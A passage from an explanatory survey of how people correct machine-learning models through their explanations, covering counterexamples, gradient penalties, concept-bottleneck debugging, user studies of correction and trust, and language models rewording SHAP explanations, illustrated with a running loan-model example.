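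A counterexample is a copy of the case with a marked input changed and the label kept the same. This differs from a counterfactual, which changes an input in order to change the output. Suppose the lender's model also uses the hour at which an application arrived, and the officer marks both the hour and the postcode rating as irrelevant. With three counterexamples for each marked input, the program adds 2 × 3 = 6 training items, as well as the original case:

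| Training item | Postcode rating | Hour | All other inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 23:00 | Unchanged | Repaid |
| Copy 1 | 0.2 | 23:00 | Unchanged | Repaid |
| Copy 2 | 0.5 | 23:00 | Unchanged | Repaid |
| Copy 3 | 0.8 | 23:00 | Unchanged | Repaid |
| Copy 4 | 1.0 | 09:00 | Unchanged | Repaid |
| Copy 5 | 1.0 | 14:00 | Unchanged | Repaid |
| Copy 6 | 1.0 | 18:00 | Unchanged | Repaid |

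Copies 1 to 3 differ only in their postcode rating. A weighted sum can give them all the same score only if the rating's weight is zero, so training on the copies moves the weight towards zero. Training on the lender's older records still moves it away from zero, so a few copies may reduce the weight without making it zero.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing. They added a small grey patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for every training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three for each raised it to about 85%.

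This large improvement came from simulated corrections. A program marked every patch perfectly in every training picture, which no person would have the patience to do. In another test, corrections clearly steered a model designed to rely on few inputs but had little effect on a similar model that spread its weight over many.

### Penalising a wrong reason

Ross and colleagues had earlier taken a more direct approach. Training adjusts a model to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the loss normally measures wrong answers. They added a penalty for wrong reasons:

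L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The total loss |
| n, k, j | One training example, one possible class, and one input |
| Σ | Add up over all examples, classes, inputs or settings |
| yₙₖ | 1 if example n belongs to class k, otherwise 0 |
| ŷₙₖ | The model's probability that example n belongs to class k |
| log | The natural logarithm |
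| xₙⱼ | The value of input j in example n |
| Aₙⱼ | 1 if a person has marked input j as irrelevant for example n, otherwise 0 |
| ∂/∂xₙⱼ | How fast the quantity after it changes as xₙⱼ changes, known as the gradient |
| θᵢ | One of the model's adjustable settings, such as a weight |
| λ₁, λ₂ | The strengths of the two penalties, which the developer chooses |

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises the model if changing a marked input would change its probabilities. The third is a standard penalty that discourages extreme settings.

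If the refused applicant's district has a postcode rating of 0, her score is still −1.4 and her probability of repaying is still about 0.2. The loan model has two classes, so the sum inside the penalty is log p + log(1 − p), where p is the probability of repaying. As the postcode rating rises, the first term changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − p) and the second at a rate of −0.5 × p. The sum therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 2p), which here is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. Squaring this rate gives 0.09, and multiplying by a penalty strength of 10 adds 0.9 to the loss.

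If she went on to default, the first term would add only about 0.22 for her, so the model can reduce its loss considerably by relying less on postcode. Halving postcode's weight to 0.25 would cut the penalty from 0.9 to about 0.23. The penalty applies even though her postcode rating of 0 contributes nothing to her score, because a different postcode would have changed the score. But in a model with two classes, the gradient is zero at a probability of exactly 0.5, so an applicant on the borderline adds no penalty however much the model relies on postcode.

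Developers cannot choose λ₁ in the usual way, by finding the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. Those data normally contain the same misleading pattern, so a model that uses it scores well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. If λ₁ is much too large, the model doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

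The lender could also delete the postcode column or set its weight to zero, since anyone can read and edit this formula. The penalty is more useful for images, where a misleading patch may appear in a different place each time, and for inputs that matter only in some cases. It also allows for people marking things imprecisely, because it discourages the use of an input without forbidding it.

On handwritten digits with misleading grey patches, a network trained without the penalty classified 55% of the test images correctly. A network trained with the penalty and with the patches marked did as well as the same kind of network trained on digits without patches, which scored 96%. Unlike CAIPI, the method needs a model whose gradients can be calculated, so it works with neural networks but not decision trees.

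Sometimes nobody knows in advance which inputs a model should rely on. For such cases, Ross and colleagues trained a series of models, penalising each for relying on the inputs that earlier models had used most. An expert can then compare several accurate models and choose the one that relies on the most sensible inputs. In the digit experiment, the second model avoided the patches, but a later one used some of them again.

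### Correcting a model of plant disease

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the penalty to a real scientific problem. They photographed discs cut from healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves. One set of images was in ordinary colour, and the other was hyperspectral, which recorded many more wavelengths of light. A neural network distinguished healthy from infected leaves with 99% accuracy on the hyperspectral images, which seemed too good for such a hard task.

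Heatmaps showed that the network often identified infected samples by the nutrient gel under the leaf, which reflected light differently when the leaf was infected. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers marked the background as irrelevant in the images and retrained the network with a version of the penalty.

| Test of the hyperspectral network | Before correction | After correction |
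|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The figures average the accuracy for healthy and infected leaves, so 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected network did worse on the original images because it could no longer use the gel, but it did much better when the gel held no clue to whether a leaf was infected. Schramowski and colleagues had no images without the misleading background, so they made these tests by altering the images they had. The correction did not stop the network for ordinary colour images from using the background. Those images contain less information about the leaf itself, so that network had less to use instead.

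The biologist gave the researchers one general rule, which they applied to all the images. This saved her from marking each one, but it worked only because the background was wrong in every image.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested CAIPI, the penalty and a combination of the two on photographs of people, to make a network focus on the person instead of the surroundings. Without corrections, the network was 74.6% accurate. Only two of the 22 corrected versions were more accurate, and the better one gained less than a percentage point, or about two of the 257 test photographs. The version that focused best on the person was 66.1% accurate. The simulated corrections also treated clothing as part of the person, so the network could still rely on stereotypes about clothes.

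### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

Marking pixels is slow, and pixels mean little to most people. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether an image contains concepts that people can name, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predicts the label from those concepts. People can therefore correct the model using the same concepts it uses to make predictions.

Many of these corrections fix only one case. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding a single concept to an image's caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the types of image the model most often got wrong. But the researchers chose a concept associated with the right answer. The classifier itself also did not change, so it would make the same mistake on the next image. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead describes a way to estimate how a model would change if someone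 corrected the concept labels in its training data, without retraining it from scratch.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) presents CBDebug, a method for changing what a model learns. A person marks the concepts that should not matter, and the program scores every training image for those concepts, so one mark can affect the whole training set. The program then gives more weight to images that break the misleading pattern, such as a waterbird on grass, and mixes other backgrounds into images that follow it.

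Six people used the method on models that classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The table shows the results for a model built on CLIP, a large network trained on images and text. The "worst group" is the combination of bird and background that the model classified least accurately.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.5% | 25.8% |
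| Marked concepts removed | 61.2% | 13.9% |
| Concepts removed, then ordinary retraining | 66.9% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% |

Using corrections from six people, CBDebug doubled the accuracy for the worst-performing group, although results varied widely between sessions. Corrections from real people are better evidence than simulated ones, but six people are too few to show how often users would mark the wrong concepts.

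Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to language models. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes concept ablation fine-tuning, a method by Casademunt and colleagues. Researchers look for patterns in a language model's internal activity that represent an unwanted concept, then block those patterns while they train the model on a new task, so that it has to learn the task without them. The method depends on interpreting the patterns correctly, because the person acts on an interpretation of the model's internal activity rather than an explanation of one output.

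A system can also use an explanation to ask for the correction it needs. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot tells people which feature of a task it has not learned properly, such as how to move around a person or a laptop. They can then demonstrate that part instead of working out the problem from the robot's movements. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system physical activities and corrected its account of what it had learned. Their corrections made the resulting programs 16.7% more complete on average, but not significantly more correct.

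### When only the explanation improves

All these methods depend on the explanation reflecting what the model computes. If it doesn't, people may never see a fault in the model. Ross and colleagues combined data on flowers and breast cancer, and trained a network that relied heavily on the flower measurements. LIME identified only one important input, which came from the cancer data. Someone reading that explanation would have had no reason to mark the flower measurements.

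Another danger of training a model to give better explanations is that the explanations may improve more than the model does. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added three kinds of misleading clue: a coloured square, a type of background, and a tint over the whole image. They compared methods that constrain the explanation with methods that change the training images.

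Constraining the explanation increased the share of importance it gave to the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images without the misleading pattern rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it worked less well for the tint, which also affected the clothing. The researchers chose the penalty strength that worked best on images without the pattern. Developers often lack such images, so the gains in practice could be smaller.

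Penalties did correct the digit and hyperspectral networks, but a better-looking explanation is weak evidence of a better model. The lender should test the corrected loan model by changing only the postcode rating. If two otherwise identical applicants with ratings of 0 and 1 still differ by 0.4 points, the model still relies on postcode, whatever the explanation shows. An auditor should be equally careful, because a lender could train a model to produce respectable explanations while leaving most of its behaviour unchanged.

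Concept models can have a similar fault. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that corrections worked less well when concept scores carried extra information about the label, a problem called leakage. For example, the score for "beak" might also carry information about the background, and correcting the named concept would leave that information in place.

### When the model finds another shortcut

A model that can no longer use one misleading clue may start relying on another. When Enouen and Galhotra removed background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" and retrained the bird model in the ordinary way, it began to rely on "water" and "bamboo". The training images still linked birds with backgrounds, so other background concepts were just as useful.

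The loan model could also switch to a new shortcut. If the lender penalises the use of postcode, retraining might increase the weight on the branch where someone applied, since most people use one nearby. The penalty would not apply to the branch, because it covers only the inputs that somebody has marked. The lender would have to explain the retrained model, look for new shortcuts and correct it again. If every input that predicts repayment also reveals where people live, correcting the explanation cannot separate the two, and the lender needs different data.

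### When one person's correction harms others

Removing the marked concepts from the bird model roughly halved its accuracy on the worst group, from 25.8% to 13.9%, while average accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. In another test, where a language model chose which concepts to remove, average accuracy rose slightly, to 64.6%, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 2.5%. A developer who checked only the average would have thought the correction had helped.

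A user who corrects a loan model could harm people she never meets. Suppose the model accounts for seasonal work, so that a low winter income does not count against farm workers who apply in January. A loan officer in a city might mark seasonal work as irrelevant because it makes no difference to her customers. If the lender applies her correction everywhere, it could start refusing farm workers who would have repaid. Ross and colleagues' penalty can limit a correction to particular cases, but CBDebug treats a marked concept as irrelevant to the whole task.

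A correction that helps the worst-served group can make a model less accurate on average. On photographs of celebrities, again with a language model marking the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm the mistakes do and who suffers it, and the person marking the concepts may not be entitled to make that judgement.

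Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that systems show people the effects of their feedback and make changes easy to reverse. They also repeat an earlier principle that a system should always honour feedback, because people may stop giving it if nothing happens. These principles conflict when two officers disagree, or when a correction helps one officer's customers but harms another's. A lender could test each proposed correction on every group of applicants before adopting it, and explain any rejection to the officer who proposed it.

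## What happens when people correct a model through its explanations?

Researchers who develop correction algorithms often replace the user with a program that gives the right answer every time. A real user, such as a loan officer, may misread an explanation, "correct" something that was already right, or give up after ten minutes. Experiments with people test whether corrections still help, and how making corrections changes people's opinion of the system.

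### Sorting email by editing the explanation

EluciDebug, the email sorter that Simone Stumpf worked on, lets people change a model by editing its explanation. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer who wants a colleague's messages about hockey in one folder and his messages about their project in another. If she only moves a hockey message to the right folder, the program can't tell whether she moved it because of its topic or its sender.

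EluciDebug looks like an ordinary email program with a folder for each topic. When the user opens a message, she sees the words that influenced the model's prediction of its folder. Larger words are stronger evidence, and their colour shows which folder they support. A bar chart shows how many messages each folder holds, because the model is also more likely to predict fuller folders. Another panel lists every word the model uses, with bars showing how common each word is in each topic. The user can add or delete words, or drag a bar higher to give a word more weight.

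The model estimates how likely a word is in each folder:

P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

F is how often the word occurs in the folder's messages. p is an extra count, normally 1, which stops an unseen word from having a probability of zero. The sums cover all the words the model uses. When the user drags a bar higher, the program raises p, as if the word had occurred more often.

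Suppose the model uses ten words, which occur 100 times in total in each folder. "Stanley", as in ice hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is 4/110 for hockey and 1/110 for baseball, so each "Stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 4. If the user raises p for hockey to 5, the probability becomes 8/114, and each "Stanley" multiplies the odds by about 7.7 instead. F grows as she files more messages, so the program raises p in proportion so that her correction doesn't lose its effect.

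Kulesza and colleagues based the design of EluciDebug on two sets of principles. Explanations should describe the model in use rather than a simpler one, and include everything important without overwhelming people. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself, undo them, and see even their small effects. The program should always act on these corrections. EluciDebug therefore starts with only ten words and has unlimited undo. Arrows mark every number that has just risen or fallen, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed.

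The researchers tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Everyone had 30 minutes to improve a model that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. The model had learned from only ten messages, and another 1,185 were available to label. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

| Average result | Labels only | EluciDebug |
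|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.16 points | 0.34 points |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Understanding of the model (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Final F1 if the model uses every word but only the labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few others. Each point in the table is 0.01 of F1. Each action in EluciDebug improved the model about twice as much as a label did in the other version. But people using EluciDebug took fewer actions, so their models' final F1 was only eight points higher.

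Their scores for understanding were 52% higher, mostly because they recognised that the model used words with no obvious link to a topic. This probably overstates what they had learned, because during the test they had a list of the model's words like the one in EluciDebug, and the other group did not. Few people in either group understood that the size of a folder mattered.

The last row of the table comes from a later analysis that used all the words in the labelled messages but ignored people's corrections to words, so it mainly compares 182 labels with 47. Even so, it shows a drawback of the short word list, which made the model easier to understand but kept it from making full use of many labels. The word tools also seem to have led people to label less. Three EluciDebug users labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages. Correcting words is therefore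 most useful when examples are scarce, for instance when a lender introduces a new type of loan.

### Healthcare workers and a diabetes model

People can also correct a model by changing its training data. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 nurses, paramedics, trainees and others who had cared for diabetes patients to improve a model that predicted who had diabetes. The training data covered 768 women and contained many suspicious zeros.

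Participants saw one of three dashboards. One explained the data, showing an overall quality score, how each measurement varied, and which values looked abnormal. Another explained the model through its most important inputs and main decision rules. The third combined the two. All three let people drop inputs and exclude patients by hand, or choose data problems for the program to fix automatically. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from 80%.

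| Dashboard | People | Manual attempts that raised accuracy | Automatic attempts that raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 25 | 64% | 43% |
| Model | 27 | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 18 | 75% | 59% |

Sixteen of the 18 people with the combined dashboard improved their model's accuracy, and their models were significantly more accurate than those of either other group. The paper reports that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group did so, but these percentages fit the group sizes only if they are swapped. Either way, those two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

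People who used the combined dashboard found it more work, but they trusted and understood the system about as well as the other groups did. The researchers excluded 22 of the 92 people they recruited for not finishing the task or the questions. If the groups started out roughly equal in size, the combined dashboard group lost the most people, and those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

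The gain in accuracy also may not mean that the models improved. People could try many changes and keep whichever gave the highest accuracy on the screen, so some gains may have come from luck. A fairer test would check the final models on patients whose results weren't used to make that choice. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much people would have achieved by trial and error.

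In interviews with another 30 healthcare workers, 16 thought that explanations of the model alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on. They already had opinions about which measurements mattered, and a chart of the ones that most affected the model's predictions didn't tell them what to change. Explanations of the data were more useful. For example, one person realised that the extreme values probably came from a fault in the system rather than from the patients.

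People succeeded more often with manual changes than with automatic ones, but they chose which to use, so the controls may not explain the difference. Bhattacharya and colleagues planned a randomised study of the controls. They also planned further work on explanations of individual patients and on steering a model through conversation.

### Advice and trust in DARPA's programme

Two teams in DARPA's programme encouraged the idea that explanations work better when people can act on them. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* is a retrospective on the EQUAS project, whose team first tried heatmaps, sentences and lists of inputs as explanations. These had limited benefits when people only looked at them, for example while learning to identify birds. Other teams were getting better results from interaction, so the EQUAS team let people edit explanations and changed the system to act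 on the edits. The other teams' results are a reason to test editable explanations, but the teams worked on different tasks, so interaction may not be why those results were better.

The other team, at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on self-driving cars. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to describe the scene, choose an action based on the description, and drive accordingly. The "advice" is mainly general rules that people supply during training, such as slowing down when the road is wet. In a simulator, the researchers also gave the car hints such as "the light is red".

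*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, cites work by Kim and colleagues for the claim that taking advice increases trust "significantly beyond explanations alone". The evidence is thin. Kim and colleagues recruited 20 people online and asked them to rate their trust in the car from 1 to 5. Ten saw only how the car behaved. The other ten saw it with explanations, and also saw how it behaved before and after receiving advice. Only these ten could compare advice with explanations, and they may have trusted the advised car more because it drove better. A fair test of advice itself would compare two cars that drive equally well, only one of which takes advice.

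### When correcting mistakes makes a system look worse

Correcting a system can also lower people's opinion of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) build on their 2020 experiment, in which people who corrected a face detector trusted it less and thought it less accurate than people who didn't, whether or not the detector improved.

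The 2026 paper reports three experiments. In the first, people reviewed 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told half the participants that the system was learning from their feedback, but it was right 80% of the time in every round.

In the other two experiments, a system sorted 45 textbook passages into history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. One group gave no feedback that would change the system. Another group corrected the predicted subject and rated the words, and a third did both and also chose better words. The researchers told these last two groups that the system was updating, but it wasn't. The third experiment repeated the second with the passages in varying orders.

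| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 students |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on estimated accuracy | Borderline, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy from first round to last | Fell (0.022) | Rose (0.166) | Rose (0.045) |

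The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, which here measure roughly how much of the variation in people's estimates the round accounted for. In the second experiment, the round accounted for about 17%.

With faces, people who corrected the boxes were more likely than people who only marked results right or wrong to think that the system had got worse. This effect was significant but small, accounting for about 4% of the variation. According to the paper's summary, correcting objective errors also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the evidence for that comes from the 2020 experiment. The new face experiment reused 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

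Honeycutt and colleagues think people remember mistakes better after spending time repairing them. A face is either in the box or not, so every correction reminds the user that the system failed. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, and may feel more like teaching the system to think as the user does. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't isolate the effect. Unlike the face detector, the text system gave reasons for its answers, which could also account for the difference. People who gave the text system no feedback also thought it was improving, so a feeling of having taught it can't fully explain that impression.

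Being able to influence a system can lead people to overrate it. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study of a tool that recommends academic papers, in which people who could adjust its settings judged the same recommendations more relevant than people who could not. Loan officers might therefore trust a model more after correcting it, even though the model is no better. If they mostly correct obvious errors, such as a misread income, they might instead lose confidence in a model that is usually right.

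### Does it matter when people see the mistakes?

The order in which people see a system's mistakes could also affect their corrections. An officer whose first ten cases include six bad explanations may distrust the next good one, while an officer who starts with good ones may stop checking them.

Nourani and colleagues found a similar effect in 2021. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that study who saw the AI succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. But the participants chose which cases to inspect and couldn't correct the AI, so the findings may not apply well to people whose job is to correct explanations.

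Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 people in total, using a fictitious image classifier. Each blurred image contained one face, and a box marked where the classifier had supposedly found it. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

In the first experiment, 359 people each saw the same 40 images, and the box was right in 60% of them. Only the order differed:

| Group | Correct boxes in the first half | Correct boxes in the second half |
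|---|---|---|
| Improving | 40% | 80% |
| Constant | 60% | 60% |
| Worsening | 80% | 40% |

The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. On average, people's boxes covered 75% or 76% of the correct area in all three groups, and ratings of trust and accuracy were nearly identical. The clearest effect was on difficult images where the classifier's box was wrong. People who had seen most of the mistakes early were slightly less inclined to follow the classifier, and their final boxes overlapped its boxes by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups.

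The second experiment tested whether people's first impressions of the classifier last after an update. Another 354 people completed a session in which 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct. They then waited five seconds while the classifier supposedly learned from everyone's feedback. In the next session, all three groups saw the same images, with 60% of the boxes correct. Participants' boxes covered an average of 78% of the correct area in every group, and the earlier session had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with or trusted the classifier.

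The two sets of results can both be right. Someone who has to check every box gets fresh evidence each time, and a face is easy to recognise even if the last five boxes were wrong. People have more reason to rely on a first impression when they can't easily check an answer. Loan officers are closer to this second case, because they don't know who will default. A lender could easily reduce the risk from first impressions by giving each officer the cases in a different random order.

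### Whose corrections are useful?

Some of the corrections people made in Pesenti and colleagues' experiments were poor, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the correct area on easy images but only 62% on difficult ones. People also moved boxes that were already right. On difficult images with a correct box, their final boxes overlapped it by only 67% on average, so a model trained on this feedback would have learned to give some worse explanations. The blur and the time limit made these mistakes more likely than in an unhurried task.

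Correction algorithms usually request corrections for the cases where the model is least certain, and people may find the same cases hard. Software could let people skip a case, or collect corrections from several people and use only the ones they agree on.

How useful a correction is also depends on what the person knows. Most people can point to a face or name a word related to hockey. Judging medical data takes training, and even trained people disagree. One participant in the EXMOS interviews said that some specialist doctors might consider insulin important for predicting diabetes, but nurses don't. The refused loan applicant is the best person to say that her missed payment was the bank's mistake, but she has no special knowledge of how well missed payments predict default. The lender should use her correction to fix her record, and ask experienced officers and its own analysts whether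 the model gives missed payments too much weight.

People don't always want the responsibility of correcting a model. Six of the ten interviewees who saw only explanations of the EXMOS model feared that a wrong change could lead to bad predictions. Some healthcare workers suggested making changes as a group, or having senior colleagues approve them. Approval would catch some mistakes, but it would take up the time of senior colleagues, who have the least to spare.

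Giving people more control over a model often demands more effort from them. Honeycutt and colleagues cite several studies in which extra control increased mental effort and made people engage less with the controls. EluciDebug users did not report a heavier workload than people who only labelled messages, but their task was limited to sorting email about sport for half an hour. Where one general rule is valid, like the plant biologist's rule about backgrounds, a lender should ask for it before asking officers to correct explanations one at a time.

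### Can people tell what their corrections changed?

People are poor at judging whether a system has improved. In Honeycutt and colleagues' experiments, participants thought one system had got worse and another had got better, though neither had changed. So a message such as "thank you, the model has been updated" does little to protect people against a bad correction.

Showing a new accuracy figure after a correction helps, but may not be enough. One healthcare worker who used EXMOS and saw only explanations of its model said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". EluciDebug made the link between corrections and their effects clearer by marking each message whose predicted folder had just changed.

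The lender could do the same with old loans. Suppose an officer marks the postcode rating as irrelevant, and the lender tests the corrected model on 100 loans whose outcomes it knows. The screen might show six changed decisions, four now right and two now wrong. The officer could check whether the two new mistakes had something in common, such as a type of customer she rarely meets. With only six changes, the net gain of two could easily be luck, so the lender should test many more loans before adopting the correction.

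### What a pretend update can show

The systems in Honeycutt and colleagues' and Pesenti and colleagues' experiments did not learn from people's corrections. The researchers had good reason to keep them constant, because when a system improves, it is hard to tell whether people trust it more because it got better or because they had a say. Keeping the system constant separates the two effects, provided people believe it is learning from them. In the face experiment, participants who were told about updates rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at 4.71 out of 7, which suggests only moderate belief.

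Such experiments can measure how good people's corrections are and how people feel about giving them, but not whether the corrections would improve a model, because that also depends on the algorithm and the data.

The EluciDebug and EXMOS experiments did update real models, so they are better evidence on this point. But each lasted one short session and used a public dataset, and the participants had no stake in the results. A stronger study would follow loan officers for several months. The lender could randomly assign some officers to correct the model's explanations and others to spend the same time labelling old cases, then compare the two resulting models on new loans once it knew who had repaid. It would also have to lend to some people the models would refuse, to check whether those refusals were right.

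## Can language models explain themselves and other systems to different audiences?

A loan officer can correct a model's explanation only if she understands it, and a refused applicant needs a different explanation. An employee would need hours to write one for each reader, but a language model can do it in seconds, using another program's calculation of how much each factor contributed to the decision. Language models also give advice and carry out tasks themselves, and when they do, their own behaviour needs explaining.

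Anyone can check a language model's rewrite of an explanation against the original figures. A model's explanation of its own answer needs a different test, because there is no table of contributions to compare it with.

### Rewriting one explanation for several readers

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposed a division of labour in which technical methods produce an explanation, users help refine it, and a language model words it for non-experts, and illustrated the idea with case studies. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presented XstrAI, a system for the last step, and tried to measure whether its texts stayed true to the evidence.

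XstrAI starts with a fixed record of one case. The record holds the prediction, the SHAP contributions, the meaning of each input and a list of claims that the text must not make. It is the same for every audience, so the texts can differ only in how they present the evidence. Three language-model agents then work in turn. A planner decides the order, tone and level of detail from a written profile of a clinician, a patient or a data scientist. A writer produces the text, and a reviewer checks five things:

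- whether everything in the text comes from the record
- whether it keeps the direction and relative size of each contribution
- whether it describes the model's behaviour rather than a diagnosis or a cause
- whether it avoids giving medical advice
- whether it suits the audience

The reviewer can send a text back up to twice. In one case, the writer told a patient that several factors explained why the model had predicted a stroke. The reviewer noticed that two of them, high blood pressure and gender, had pushed the prediction away from a stroke.

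Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on 208 predictions of diabetes or stroke. Three other language models always correctly identified each text's intended audience, which isn't hard. They also ranked XstrAI's texts against those from 11 simpler set-ups. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients but third for data scientists, behind two set-ups that used a single prompt naming the reader's role. The three models' rankings often differed for the clinicians' texts, so that first place is less reliable than the one for patients.

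The texts for patients were also the least exact. A program that read the direction of each contribution from the text got it right in about 70% of cases, compared with 99% for the single prompts. Some of this gap may come from vaguer wording rather than false statements. XstrAI also moved factors that patients could change, such as weight, up the list. If the lender did this, its letter to the refused applicant would mention her income before her missed payment, although the missed payment lowered her score four times as much. She might conclude that her income mattered more, and overlook the one entry that could be the bank's mistake.

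Only 15 people took part in the evaluation, five for each audience, and they rated only XstrAI's texts. The five laypeople who played patients mostly found the texts understandable (4.2 out of 5) but were neutral about whether the texts increased trust (3.0). Nobody tested what they had understood or compared their reactions with reactions to a plainer text. The models described in the texts were right in only 68% of diabetes cases and 77% of stroke cases, and good wording does not make their predictions more reliable.

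### Checking the text against the figures

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses a stricter check. A language model reads the finished text and lists the rank, direction and value it gives for each input. A simple program compares this list with the SHAP table and reports every mismatch, and the writer then revises the text. This is easier to audit than XstrAI's reviewer, which judges the whole text at once, but it doesn't check whether the text gives medical advice or suits its audience.

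He and Martens began with 100 texts from five datasets, choosing the worst of four batches. With the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of texts containing an error fell from 30 to 3 after two revisions. Because the same model revised the texts and checked them for errors, part of the improvement may come from wording that was easier for it to process. It also sometimes reported errors in texts that were arguably correct. The researchers therefore also had five different models read each text and vote on what it meant, which improved the results for four of the five models tested as writers.

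Making the text flow better made it less accurate. When the researchers added an agent that suggested smoother wording, 25 to 28 of the 100 texts still contained errors at the end. The agent sometimes recommended grouping similar inputs, which changed their order of importance, or reversing an input's stated effect to fit common sense.

The writer made the second kind of mistake without any encouragement. One model had predicted that a student would do better partly because the student had no family support, but the text described the lack of support as a disadvantage. This is a serious fault in a tool for explaining models, because a surprising contribution is often the first sign that a model has learned something wrong. A language model describing the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective might have "corrected" the detail that doctors needed to see.

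The choice of measure matters here too, because a text that leaves out values can get a perfect score for them on one measure and zero on another. He and Martens count an omitted value as correct, whereas XstrAI's patient texts, which omit all the values, scored zero for agreement on values. Both measures compare the text only with the SHAP table, so if SHAP misrepresents the model, a text that matches the table will repeat the mistake.

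People who check thousands of explanations have to rely on automatic scores, which can themselves be wrong. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents a tool for studying this problem in models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. The tool shows how three quality scores vary across a dataset and lets people open any case to see the image, the explanation and how the program calculated each score. Using it, sixteen AI researchers and practitioners found more possible problems than they did with a spreadsheet-style display, though some preferred the simpler display for examining single cases. A lender that sends out automatically written letters would need something similar, because a low score might mean a bad letter or a bad scoring program.

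### When readers draw conclusions the explanation does not support

Even an accurate text can mislead readers. In the loan model, the applicant's income and debt ratio both lowered her score. Someone who sees two negative contributions might think both figures should go up, but raising her debt ratio would make her score worse. The contributions show how much each input counted, but she needs other information to know which way to change it.

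In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated how such mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people with no machine-learning training about a model that scored an imaginary applicant, Alex, for a higher credit-card limit. The interviewees saw three explanations, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same. After each one, they answered four questions about which inputs mattered most, whether an input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation gave enough information to answer all four questions.

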